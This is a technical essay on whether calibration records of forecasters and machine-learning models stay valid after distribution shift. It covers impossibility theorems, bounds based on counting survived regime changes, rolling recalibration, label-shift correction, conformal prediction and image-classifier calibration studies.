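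In one respect, though, the 1998 theorem counts against the view that records lapse. The method works on every sequence, including those with regime changes, as long as the outcomes keep coming in. But it does not guarantee good forecasts just after a change, because a long average can hide a short run of bad ones. If 10,000 perfectly calibrated forecasts are followed by 100 that are all 30 points too low, the average gap over the whole record is only about 0.3 points.

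The theorem also shows only that an ignorant forecaster could have produced a good record, not that a particular forecaster is ignorant. We often have other evidence of skill, such as good discrimination or a forecasting method based on known physics. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that can identify which of two experts is informed, provided that one of them is. They also describe a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which is probably infeasible. If we have established a forecaster's skill in such ways, we still need to find out whether it extends to the new regime.

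### New cases without outcomes

After a change, inputs often arrive before outcomes. A hospital may see thousands of new patients before it learns which of them fall ill, and it would be useful to tell from their characteristics alone whether its risk model was still calibrated. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that a related task is impossible without strong assumptions (*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, 2010). In that task, a learner has old cases with outcomes and new cases without them, and tries to classify the new ones.

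In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The old cases lie on the odd-numbered points and all have outcome 0, while the new cases lie on the even-numbered points and all have outcome 1. The two sets of inputs are spread along the line in almost the same way, and the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed at any point, because no point appears in both sets. Even so, the best simple rule learned from the old cases is wrong about nearly all the new ones.

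The impossibility proof compares two worlds with the same old cases and the same new inputs. Every new case has outcome 1 in one world and outcome 0 in the other. The learner gets the same data in both worlds, so it must give the same answers. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

The theorems concern classification, but the same construction works for calibration. If a source gives some of the new cases a probability p, its forecast is off by 1 − p in the first world and by p in the second. These gaps add up to 1 for every p, so the source's expected calibration errors (ECEs) in the two worlds also add up to 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Without further assumptions, no check on the new inputs can guarantee an ECE below 0.5.

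These new inputs lie outside the old range, where even those who think a record carries over claim no guarantee. But Ben-David and colleagues note that the examples still work if the new inputs also had a tiny probability under the old regime, since a record of ordinary length would probably not include them. When the inputs are photographs or full medical histories, hardly any occur twice, so a record can help only if similar inputs have similar outcomes, which is also an assumption.

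Even when every new input is familiar, we may not be able to tell from the inputs alone what kind of change has occurred. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) give an example with bell curves in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, but a version with rain is simpler. Suppose half of all days are cloudy, and it rains on 80% of cloudy days and 20% of clear ones. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on cloudy days and a 20% chance on clear ones is perfectly calibrated. Then the share of cloudy days rises to 68%.

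| | Rain on cloudy days | Rain on clear days | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's stated chance | 80% | 20% | |
| If the change is covariate shift | 80% | 20% | 0.00 |
| If the change is label shift | 94% | 50% | 0.19 |

Under label shift, the share of rainy days has risen from 50% to 80%. Both kinds of change fit the 68% figure exactly.

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, get a better result by assuming one kind of change, label shift, which lets them estimate the new calibration error by reweighting old cases. With weaker assumptions, the results are less useful. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses only new inputs to derive a limit on how far coverage can fall, but notes that the limit may be loose when nothing is known about the shift. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026),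 in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of possible answers, which must contain the right answer often enough in every class. They prove that if any shift is possible, a method without new outcomes can ensure this only by making its sets larger than necessary in some cases.

Real changes are often less severe than the worst case. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. They then estimate its accuracy on new data as the share of new cases above the same threshold. Across many image and text datasets, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also proved that every such method, including theirs, must fail on some shifts.

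### Counting changes instead of forecasts

Ten thousand forecasts from a source's present regime are a lot of evidence about whether it will stay calibrated in that regime. But they include no example of the source going through a regime change, so the sample size is zero for the question of whether it will stay calibrated after one.

Suppose instead that a source has been through k regime changes and was still calibrated after each. Let q be the chance that a change ruins its calibration, by some standard fixed in advance. If the changes are independent and comparable, the chance of surviving all k is (1 − q)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which such a run of successes would have only a 5% chance:

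(1 − q)ᵏ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Changes survived, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure at the next |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A forecaster who has issued daily forecasts for 30 years has made about 11,000 of them. If her calibration has survived five regime changes in that time, the data are still consistent with a 45% chance that the next will ruin it. Her many forecasts within each regime help establish that she stayed calibrated after each change, but they don't increase the number of changes.

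Dawid's formula for rain, applied to failures, gives a best guess rather than a bound. It puts the chance of failure at 1/7, or about 14%, after five survived changes and at about 5% after twenty. For a source that has never been through a change it gives 50%, which comes entirely from the formula's starting assumption.

Both calculations may be too generous, because real changes are seldom independent or comparable. Surviving five mild recessions is weak evidence that a forecaster will survive a banking collapse. Selection also matters. If 32 forecasters each have a 50% chance of failing at every change, on average one will survive five in a row. People looking for a forecaster with a good record will pick that one, who still has a 50% chance of failing at the next change.

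### Whether the argument proves too much

All reasoning from experience assumes that something stays the same. If a record lapsed whenever we could not prove that it was relevant to the future, every record would lapse, and past experience would give us no reason to expect bread to nourish us tomorrow. Foster and Vohra connect the results on testing forecasters to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is observed to be green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "grue", so we cannot tell from the observations alone which colour to expect after that date.

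This reply defeats the strong form of the view, which holds that a record is worthless unless we can rule out every way the future might differ from the past. The theorems of Oakes and of Ben-David and colleagues allow for almost any future, and no inference from experience could rule out every difference.

The argument from counting changes still holds, because it does not lead to general scepticism. If a source has stayed calibrated through 10,000 comparable days without a break, the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the chance of a break on the next day, which is low enough for ordinary induction. The formula does not support trusting a source through a kind of change that it has rarely or never been through. Having no proof that conditions are stable is also different from having evidence that they are not. The user of the 50% model had no particular reason to doubt it while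 the mix of cases was steady, but she does have a reason if she learns that one kind of case has become far more common.

John Norton argues in *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of a book on induction, that there are no universal rules for inductive inference. If he is right, "records carry over" and "records lapse" are both poor candidates for a general rule, and whether a record carries over depends on facts about the process in question. A moderate form of the view accepts this and holds that, after a known regime change, a record supports the source's probabilities only when combined with a claim about what has stayed the same, and that the support is no stronger than the evidence for that claim.

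Many people who think a record carries over could agree with this. They would still disagree with a moderate sceptic about what to do when nobody knows what has changed. They would keep using the old probabilities until there was evidence against them, while the sceptic would widen the probabilities into ranges covering every value the known facts allow. The width of those ranges depends on how much is known. If the user of the 50% model knows that every case has a true chance of either 30% or 70%, a change in the mix of cases can put the model's forecasts off by at most 20 points on average. Without that knowledge, the average error could be as large as 50 points, even after a perfect record of 10,000 forecasts.

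## The view that a record must be renewed

The user of the 50% model can soon resolve her doubt if outcomes keep coming in. Once the new mix has raised the event's frequency to 66%, she can expect 66 events in the next 100 cases, give or take 5. That is enough to show that 50% is now too low, and she can start stating 66% without finding out what changed.

Some people generalize from cases like this and hold that a record must be renewed. In their view, a good record justifies trust for a limited time, which depends on how quickly someone notices and corrects errors. Weather services correct their forecasts against recent observations, and economists adjust inflation models that keep missing in the same direction. On this view, we should trust a source together with a procedure for correcting it. We then need to know less about what has stayed the same, but we need fresh data.

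### Recalibrating on a rolling window

The simplest procedure uses a rolling window, which contains only the k most recent outcomes. Suppose a forecaster states each day the share of rainy days in her window, and the chance of rain jumps from 30% to 70%. After d days in the new regime, d of the k days in her window come from it, so until the window is full of new days her forecast is on average:

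30% + 40% × d/k

Even then, chance will keep moving her forecast around the true 70%, typically by √(0.7 × 0.3/k).

| Window | Days until her average forecast reaches 60% | Typical error from chance once the window is full of new days |
|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 19 | 9 points |
| 100 days | 75 | 5 points |
| 400 days | 300 | 2 points |

A short window adapts fast but is noisy. Halving the noise requires a window four times as long, which takes four times as long to adapt.

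*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) covers the case where conditions drift steadily, changing by at most Δ from one period to the next. The length of the best window is then proportional to Δ^(−2/3), and the remaining error to Δ^(1/3). If the drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long, and even with that window the error doubles.

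Forecasters seldom know Δ, but they can estimate a good window by comparing each candidate window with the shorter ones inside it. If the estimate from the last 400 days is very different from the estimate from the last 50, conditions have probably changed within the 400. The method in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) picks the longest window in which such comparisons detect no significant shift, and *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) applies a similar idea to forecasts that give a range. Neither method can detect a change that happened yesterday, because one outcome is too little data for a comparison.

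A source that states many different probabilities needs a correction for each one. Platt scaling, a common choice, multiplies the log-odds of every stated probability by one number and adds another. An analyst can refit the two numbers on all past data, refit them on a moving window of recent data, or adjust them slightly after each outcome, as in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023). According to *Parity Calibration* (2023), adjusting them after each outcome does about as well in the long run as the best single pair of numbers chosen in hindsight, but it can fail if even that pair is poor.

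### Nine years of loan defaults

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared several ways of maintaining a credit model. Their data covered 1,347,681 loans issued between 2007 and 2018, 20% of which defaulted. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018.

They left one version of the model unchanged. They recalibrated a second version each year on the previous year's outcomes, and retrained a third each year on the previous three years of loans. They recalibrated a fourth version only when the loans' characteristics had shifted moderately and calibration had also worsened, and retrained it only when the shift was severe. Volatility in the table is the sum of the average year-to-year changes in AUC and ECE. The cost column counts 1 for each recalibration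 and 5 for each retraining.

| | Mean AUC | Mean ECE | Mean Brier score | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

Rahman and Tabassum found that recalibrating the model every year cut its average ECE by about a quarter, but made its reliability vary more from year to year than leaving it alone. They suggest that a flexible correction fitted to a single year can fit that year's noise, which is the weakness of a short window. Only retraining improved the ranking of borrowers.

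The volatility results are tentative. With only nine years of data, the confidence intervals for the four versions overlap. The interval for the unchanged model, 0.033 to 0.078, doesn't contain the measured value of 0.032, probably because the resampling shuffled the order of the years. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the triggered version's thresholds by comparing 23 distinct update schedules on the same nine years, so that version would probably do less well on new data.

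The study also assumes that each year's defaults are known in time to correct the next year's forecasts. Real defaults can take six or twelve months or longer to appear, so at the start of 2012 a lender would not yet know how many of the loans from late 2011 would fail.

### Correcting for a new base rate

A lender may not have to wait for outcomes if the change is a label shift, which affects only the base rate. A standard formula then gives the new probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' theorem. For two outcomes, it amounts to adding a constant to the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

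new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of new base rate − log-odds of old base rate

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank that uses a model to sort customers' messages. Complaints normally make up 10% of messages, but after a service outage they make up 40%. The log-odds of the base rate rise from −2.20 to −0.41, a difference of 1.79. A message that the model gives a 30% chance of being a complaint has log-odds of −0.85. Adding 1.79 gives 0.94, or a probability of 72%.

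If the bank does not know the new base rate, it can estimate it from the messages alone. Saerens and colleagues start from the old base rate and correct the probability of every new case. They average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate of the base rate, and repeat the two steps until the estimate settles. In one test they trained neural networks on data split equally between two classes, then applied them to data in which one class made up only 10%. The procedure estimated that share at 14.7% on average. Correcting the probabilities with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate.

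This kind of renewal still relies on the old record. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that the procedure is sure to find the true base rate only if the classifier was fully calibrated beforehand. Earlier errors also survive the correction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that an error keeps its size in log-odds under the new base rate but can grow in probability. Suppose the bank's model used to assign a 10% probability to a group of messages of which 15% were complaints. The correction turns 10% into 40%, but the true share is now 51%, so the error has grown from 5 points to 11.

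Iqbal and colleagues tested the procedure on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options, by simulating changes in base rates on five datasets. The correction reduced Jev's ECE by 2.7 points on financial news and by 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where its calibration was initially worst, and had no significant effect on the other three. Recalibration on labelled examples from before the simulated change reduced the error far more. Much of Jev's error was therefore not due to the change, and an ordinary calibration record would have revealed it.

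The formula also fails if the outcomes start to look different. After an outage, many complaints will be about the outage, and a model trained on complaints about fees may not recognise them.

### Ranges built from past errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a record of errors into forecast ranges. Suppose a model has made 99 temperature forecasts on days that played no part in building it. The method sorts the 99 errors by size, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low. If the 90th smallest error is 4 degrees, the next forecast's 90% range is the model's prediction plus or minus 4 degrees.

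If the next day comes from the same process as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and therefore within 4 degrees. This holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model produces wide ranges. But the days must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and a regime change breaks this condition.

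*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to a known covariate shift. It weights each past error by how common its inputs will be relative to the past. If half of past days were cloudy and three-quarters of future days will be, errors from cloudy days count 1.5 times and errors from clear days 0.5 times. The range then extends just far enough to cover 90% of the total weight, which includes a share for the new case.

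They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, repeating the experiment on 5,000 random splits of the data. Without a shift, ordinary 90% ranges covered 90.2% of outcomes. When they changed the mix of inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting the errors raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and to 91.0% with weights estimated from the new inputs alone.

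Weighting reduces the effective number of past errors, which a common rule puts at (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each error. Suppose 10 of 100 past errors come from conditions that used to make up 10% of cases and now make up 90%. Those errors get a weight of 9 each and the other 90 get a weight of 1/9 each, so the effective number is only about 12. The method gives no guarantee for inputs that could not have occurred under the old regime, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) restates. For inputs that were possible but rare, it can give an unbounded range. If the new case itself carries more than 10% of the total weight, no finite 90% range is possible. The user can then see that the record contains too few similar cases, which an ordinary 90% range would not show.

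### Ranges that respond to misses

Weighted conformal prediction works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop this condition by adjusting the ranges after every outcome. Let α be the share of misses the user will accept, such as 0.10 for 90% ranges. The method builds each range with a working value α(t), which starts at α and changes as follows:

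α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and the step size γ sets how strongly the method reacts. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and widens the next range. Each success raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row have a drastic effect:

| Forecast | α(t) | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Covers 90% of past errors | Miss |
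| 2 | 0.055 | Covers 94.5% of past errors | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | Covers 99% of past errors | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Unbounded | Certain success |

Once α(t) is below zero, the range includes every possible value, so it gives no information about the outcome. It takes seven successes to bring α(t) back to zero, so forecasts 4 to 10 all have unbounded ranges.

These useless ranges are also what makes the method's guarantee possible. Too many misses would push α(t) ever lower, but below zero there can be no more misses, so α(t) can never fall below −γ. By the same reasoning it can never rise above 1 + γ. Since α(t) records the running difference between expected and actual misses, that difference stays bounded too. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T forecasts the share of misses differs from α by at most:

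(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(γT)

With the numbers above, the bound is 19/T, or 19 percentage points after 100 forecasts and 1.9 points after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one with regime changes.

Like Foster and Vohra's calibration guarantee, Gibbs and Candès's guarantee is little help in judging the next case. Suppose a method misses 80 times on 970 ordinary days and 20 times during a 30-day crisis. Its overall miss rate is exactly 10%, but during the crisis its 90% ranges failed two times out of three. Such a record is possible with γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments. A larger step would shorten the run of misses, but the ranges would swing between very narrow and unbounded. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over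 the stream of data. Gibbs and Candès also prove that coverage will usually be close to the target at individual steps, but only if conditions change little from one step to the next, so this result doesn't apply to the days after a sudden change.

The method did well in their experiments. They forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks and showed results for four where ordinary conformal ranges had clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the ordinary ranges lost coverage in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed near 90%. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, predicting Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties that reported from east to west. Whenever a new time zone began to report, coverage dropped for the ordinary ranges but not for the adaptive ones. However, they averaged coverage over 500 trading days or 300 counties, so a week of very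 poor coverage would barely show.

They also found that the volatility results depended on how they measured error. At first they divided each error by the predicted volatility, which kept the typical size of the errors fairly stable across calm and turbulent markets. When they used the undivided errors, coverage varied much more. Even a method that works on every sequence does better if its user knows what is likely to stay the same.

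### Moving an answer threshold to new questions

The same tools can be used to decide whether a language model should answer a question. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) let a model answer only if its uncertainty was below a threshold. They set the threshold on labelled questions, aiming for 95% confidence that at most 10% of the model's answers would be wrong. They used three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, which are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

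In one test they set the threshold on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions with ten options each, and applied it to ARC Challenge, a set of easier science questions. Llama answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5% when they set the threshold on ARC itself. Qwen and Gemma answered none. Both had been wrong on more than half of the MMLU-Pro questions, so no useful threshold could keep their errors there within 10%. Moving thresholds between two sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, also made the models answer nothing.

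Salem and colleagues then added labelled ARC questions. The table gives the share of ARC questions that Llama answered.

| Threshold based on | No new labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Old questions, weighted to resemble the new | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| New questions only | 0% | 0% | 28% | 56% | 70% |
| Old and new questions together | 29% | 33% | 34% | 36% | 42% |

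The zero at 25 new questions follows from the formula for counting regime changes. Even if a model gets all 25 right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 11%, and the bound first drops below 10% at 29 right answers. With 50 new labels or fewer, Llama could answer more often using the old questions than using the new ones. With 100 or more, it could answer most often using the new questions alone, and mixing in the old ones made the threshold needlessly strict. These figures measure how often Llama answered, not its accuracy.

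A threshold set before a change can also be too loose afterward. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then made half of the test questions hard. Qwen's error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials, up from 11% without the change. They measured difficulty by Qwen's own uncertainty, which exaggerates the effect, but the figure was still 31% when they used another model's uncertainty instead.

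Changing the prompt could have a similar effect. When a new prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen's error rate under the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the permitted level. Resetting the threshold with answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but Qwen then answered 36% of questions instead of 67%. For Llama and Gemma, the same change made the old threshold too strict. Nobody could have predicted from the old record whether the threshold would become too loose or too strict.

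### When renewal works

A record can be renewed only as fast as outcomes arrive. Suppose a source's 90% forecasts start coming true only 70% of the time, and a user flags the source if at least 5 of its last 20 forecasts were wrong. This rule flags a sound source about 4% of the time, and it detects the change about 76% of the time once all 20 forecasts come from the new regime. A daily rain forecaster produces 20 outcomes in under three weeks, but a quarterly inflation forecaster takes five years, and conditions may have changed again by then. Gibbs and Candès assume that every outcome arrives before the next forecast and leave delayed outcomes as an open problem. Until the outcomes arrive, a user who believes in renewal has to rely on the old record or use wide ranges, which is the same choice that divides the other two views.

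The outcomes must also be recorded correctly. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, Qwen went from answering 85% of questions to answering 8.5%, because the false labels looked like errors. That failure is at least safe, but if the people who check a system's answers tend to mark plausible mistakes as correct, the threshold will become too loose, and each new round of checking will seem to confirm it. Outcomes can also be missing in a biased way. A lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so it can renew its record only for the kind of borrower it already accepts.

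Finally, someone has to bear the errors that reveal the change. In the alarm example, the user should expect about six wrong forecasts out of 20 instead of two. A lender can absorb a few more bad loans, and a bank can apologise for misrouted messages. But the adaptive method widens its ranges only after a miss, which is too late if the first miss leads to a dam collapse. And if the decision is a one-off, there is no later forecast to correct.

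## Image classifiers and clinical risk models on changed data

When outcomes arrive too late to update a source's calibration record, people have to choose a source by its existing record. Image classifiers are a good test of whether this works. A researcher can blur photographs without changing their correct labels, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and measure a classifier's calibration on both versions. Repeating this for many classifiers shows whether those best calibrated on the original photographs are also best calibrated on the blurred ones.

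### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. They also found that temperature scaling, the correction that Yu and colleagues later adapted to several domains, worked surprisingly well on most datasets. If zᵢ is the classifier's raw score for answer i and T is the temperature, the corrected probability of that answer is:

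pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top answer gets a probability of 87% at temperature T = 1 and 67% at T = 2. An analyst chooses the T that gives the right answers the highest likelihood on held-out data.

A single temperature cannot correct different degrees of overconfidence. For example, a classifier choosing between two answers might be 90% confident about every clear picture but right about only 80% of them, and 80% confident about every blurred picture but right about only 55% of them.

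| Temperature | Confidence on clear pictures (80% right) | Confidence on blurred pictures (55% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 90% | 80% |
| 1.6 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 68% | 61% |
| 6.9 | 58% | 55% |

An analyst who has only clear pictures will choose a correction of 1.6, which leaves the classifier 15 points overconfident on blurred ones. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) tentatively suggests that corrections fitted to familiar data fail on changed data because such data are usually harder, so the classifier makes more mistakes and needs a different correction.

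Real classifiers show the same pattern. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Temperature scaling reduced a network's ECE from 0.015 to 0.003 on clean photographs, but only from 0.148 to 0.107 on corrupted ones, where accuracy dropped from 96% to 70%.

### Which methods held up in 2019

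In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several other methods on changed data. They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each to photographs from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They also randomly replaced some of the category labels in records of clicks on online advertisements.

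One alternative, dropout, switches off random parts of a network and averages the predictions from many such runs. Another trains ten networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. The table gives the ECE over all changed versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
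|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, no correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling did about as well as the other methods under mild corruption, but its expected calibration error (ECE) increased significantly as the corruption got worse. It was still better than no correction on photographs, but worse on ad clicks. Averaging ten networks did not reduce the ECE on ad clicks either, although it gave better Brier scores at most levels of change.

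The averaged networks did best on photographs. To check whether this was only because ten networks have more capacity than one, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, but this did not help under medium or heavy corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

They concluded that better calibration and accuracy on familiar data did not usually lead to better calibration on changed data. In an extreme case, a Bayesian method that learns a range of values for each of a network's weights had the lowest accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits but by far the best Brier score once the digits were strongly rotated or moved sideways. This advantage did not carry over to ImageNet, where the researchers found it hard to get the method to work at all.

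### Newer architectures

Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for the same kind of network. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared different architectures and published measurements for 180 models from 16 families. Besides corrupted ImageNet photographs, it used three other sets of images: new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure (ImageNet-V2); drawings, cartoons and sculptures of the same kinds of objects (ImageNet-R); and photographs that other researchers had selected because an older network misclassified them (ImageNet-A).

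Calibration still worsened as corruption increased, but more slowly for two recent architectures, Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. The difference remained after temperature scaling. Unlike older image networks, neither architecture uses convolution, which scans an image in small patches. Minderer and colleagues also found that the architectures with the best calibration on ImageNet had the best calibration on the changed datasets. If no other model beat a given model on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet, none did on the changed data either.

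These results are compatible with those of 2019. Temperature scaling improves a network's record on familiar data and changes nothing else about the network, so the improvement may not carry over to other data. A difference between architectures may reflect how the networks process images, which is more likely to matter on other data too.

Within a family of models, however, calibration on familiar data could be misleading. Larger models tended to have slightly worse calibration than smaller ones on ImageNet, but in most families they had better calibration on heavily corrupted photographs. Someone who chose a model's size by its ECE on ImageNet would often have picked one with worse calibration on the corrupted photographs.

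Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a sharper reversal. They compared three older models (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) with three they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), whose architectures date from 2022 and 2023. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). The newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidence implied.

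On ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. ConvNeXt's ECE must therefore have been between 0.057 and 0.072, and ViT's between 0.054 and 0.089. ViT's ECE had been 0.056 lower than ConvNeXt's on familiar photographs, but on ImageNet-V2 it was at most 0.018 lower and may have been higher.

Hekler and colleagues attribute the improvement to two errors that partly cancel. Changed data usually push a model towards overconfidence, which offsets some of its initial underconfidence. Suppose a model is 77% confident on familiar photographs and right about 86% of them, and that on changed photographs it is 72% confident and right about 75%. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy has fallen from 9 points to 3, but the model has become less accurate and is no better at estimating its own accuracy.

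Recalibrating such a model on familiar data can therefore worsen its calibration on changed data. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016 but raised its ECE on ImageNet-A. It also raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest intensity of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. After recalibration, the newer models were still better calibrated than the older ones.

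The pattern did not extend to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the models to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional models, ResNet and ConvNeXt, had the best calibration on all four datasets, contrary to what the 2021 results for ViT suggest. When the researchers corrupted the skin photographs, every model's ECE rose along with its error rate. They infer that the newer models were robust on ImageNet because of how they were trained, especially on huge numbers of similar pictures, rather than because of their architecture. The study could not separate these causes because it had only six models, which differ in many ways.

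### Natural changes in eight tasks

A hospital is more likely to face a new scanner than pixelated X-rays, although artificial corruptions such as pixelation are convenient for testing. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with natural changes in the data. The last column shows where they saw a trade-off between calibration on changed data and on familiar data.

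| Task | What changed | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Living things, 17 classes | Subgroups within each class | Yes |
| General objects, 30 classes | Subgroups within each class | Yes |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Staining | Yes |
| Disease in chest X-rays | Scanner, patients, prevalence | Yes |
| Diabetic eye disease | Equipment, patients, prevalence | Yes |
| Breast density in mammograms | Scanner | No clear pattern |
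| Wildlife photographs | Location, mix of species | No clear pattern |
| Objects, 345 classes | Photographs to other kinds of image | No clear pattern |

For single models, the most reliable correction was to add photographs of textures to the data used for recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one for every ten familiar images. Recalibrating with textures gave the best calibration on changed data in all eight tasks, even though the textures were unrelated to any of the tasks and looked nothing like the medical images. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a newer method designed for changed data. Once the researchers controlled for the use of textures, the choice of correction method made no significant difference.

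The textures probably help by making the recalibration data harder, since none of the possible answers fits them. That would raise the temperature, much as it rises from 1.6 for clear pictures to 3 for blurred ones in the table. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble* explains the trade-off in the same way for methods that add noise to the familiar images: a temperature that suits harder images is too high for easy ones.

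Training methods could have a similar effect. Label smoothing trains a model towards slightly less than 100% confidence in the right answer, and entropy regularisation penalises predictions that are too concentrated on one answer. Without any correction after training, the two together gave the lowest ECE on changed data in seven of the eight tasks. In the two tasks with changed subgroups, the ECE was half that of ordinary training. This benefit also often came with worse calibration on familiar data, at least for models built on large pretrained ones.

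Starting from a foundation model, a large model that others had already trained on a broad collection of images, improved calibration on both familiar and changed data. Averaging the predictions of three models did too, and combining the two measures gave the best results overall. Averaging also changed how best to recalibrate. Correcting each model before averaging worked better on changed data, while correcting the average worked better on familiar data. Adding textures often made both corrections worse. Roschewitz and colleagues consider Yu and colleagues' multi-domain method impractical because the known domains would have to capture the coming change.

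### Choosing a classifier by its record

A low ECE on familiar data is weak evidence that a classifier will be well calibrated on changed data, especially if the low ECE comes from recalibration. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt and ViT had almost the same ECE on ImageNet (0.016 and 0.021), although they responded very differently to changed data. A buyer would learn more from the record before recalibration, especially from whether the classifier was overconfident or underconfident. Changed data usually push classifiers toward overconfidence, so if two classifiers are both off by five points, an equal shift would leave the underconfident one better calibrated.

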